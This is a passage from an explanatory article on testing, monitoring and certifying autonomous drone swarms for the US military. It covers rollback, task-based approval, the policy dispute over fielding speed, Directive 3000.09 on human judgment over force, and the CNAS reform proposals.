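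Another criterion should be whether the system has operated outside the tested conditions, even if it succeeded. If the tests covered winds up to 10 metres a second and a unit searches successfully at 14, the flight is useful evidence but does not by itself extend the operating envelope. A monitor that reports only failures would not flag such a flight.

According to the manual, testers should also support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. The drones in a swarm need to switch together, because if only those within radio range go back to the old software, the swarm will be running a mix of versions that nobody tested.

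Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on it, as the unrepaired faults in Patriot's identification equipment showed. Each trigger should therefore come with the name of a person who can suspend flights and a description of the evidence needed to resume them.

### Approving one task at a time

The Department of Defense proposes task-based certification, in which an autonomous system is approved for particular tasks first and for others as evidence accumulates, much as people earn qualifications during training. The search swarm could first be approved for stationary patrols in open hills. Approval for deep valleys, and later for moving patrols, would require further tests.

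This gives units something useful early and keeps the evidence close to actual use. However, tasks can interact just as drones can. A swarm might pass separate tests of searching and relaying messages, then fail when half its drones try to relay messages during a search. Testers should treat any combination of tasks that can occur in one flight as a task of its own. Five tasks would form ten pairs, though the programme's operating rules could exclude some of them.

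### The dispute over speed

The Trump administration wants autonomous systems in service sooner. The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires testing and validation, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review.

Hegseth has reorganised the department around the same goal. In July 2026 he ordered the creation of a manager for unmanned systems with a direct reporting line (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a response to a buying system that cannot keep pace with technology. By December, a memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal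 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A spokesperson for the department's counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

There are good reasons to field a system quickly. Testing has diminishing returns, especially when every run uses the same simulator, and delay leaves units without equipment that might save lives. Service also produces evidence that a test range cannot, such as how real crews use the system and how a real enemy responds.

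Critics reply that a harmful interaction may then go unnoticed until it has done harm. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego called for deliberation before the armed forces rush ahead. Puresource News quotes Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven and its Joint AI Center, as calling speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

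Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is weaker than what a defence official told NOTUS, which was that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the directive maintains this. Approving each strike also gives a person no control over how the drones interact between strikes.

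A rough calculation illustrates the tradeoff between testing longer and fielding sooner. Suppose a harmful interaction occurs in one mission out of 200. If the simulator includes its cause, 300 simulated missions have a 78% chance of revealing it. If the department skips those runs and units fly 50 missions a day, they will encounter it after about four days on average. If the repair takes another 30 days and they keep flying, they can expect seven or eight more cases. But postponing fielding for six months to look for the fault would mean carrying out about 9,000 missions without the system.

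Fielding the search drones early could be the better choice if the interaction wastes a few minutes of searching. For armed drones that might attack friendly troops, eight cases would be intolerable. The argument for monitoring is also weaker when a system sees little use before a war. Peacetime flights with five drones and no jamming would produce a reassuring record but little evidence of how 100 drones would behave under attack.

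In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes several reforms that would make testing both faster and better. It wants operators to work with developers from early on, and testers to keep discussing performance measures with both. It also wants contracts to require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI methods that raise new testing problems, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI". It says the department should identify systems that need extra scrutiny by their characteristics, without relying on broad definitions of AI or on vendors' own reports. For swarms, one such characteristic could be that the machines change their behaviour in response to one another, though the executive summary does not suggest this.

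The think tank also recommends validated simulation tools that programmes can share, including models of friendly and enemy forces. These would make it much easier to simulate the search drones alongside another service's aircraft. But a mistake in a shared model would affect every programme that used it, so live tests and an occasional independent simulator would still be necessary.

The CNAS proposal on test safety may help most with emergent behaviour. Rules written for crewed aircraft protect the people on board, and CNAS argues that test policy should reflect the different risks of uncrewed systems. Over an empty range, testers could fly cheap drones without the separate altitudes that the Naval Postgraduate School used for its 50 aircraft. They would have to accept some collisions, but they would learn before fielding how the drones behave when crowded together.
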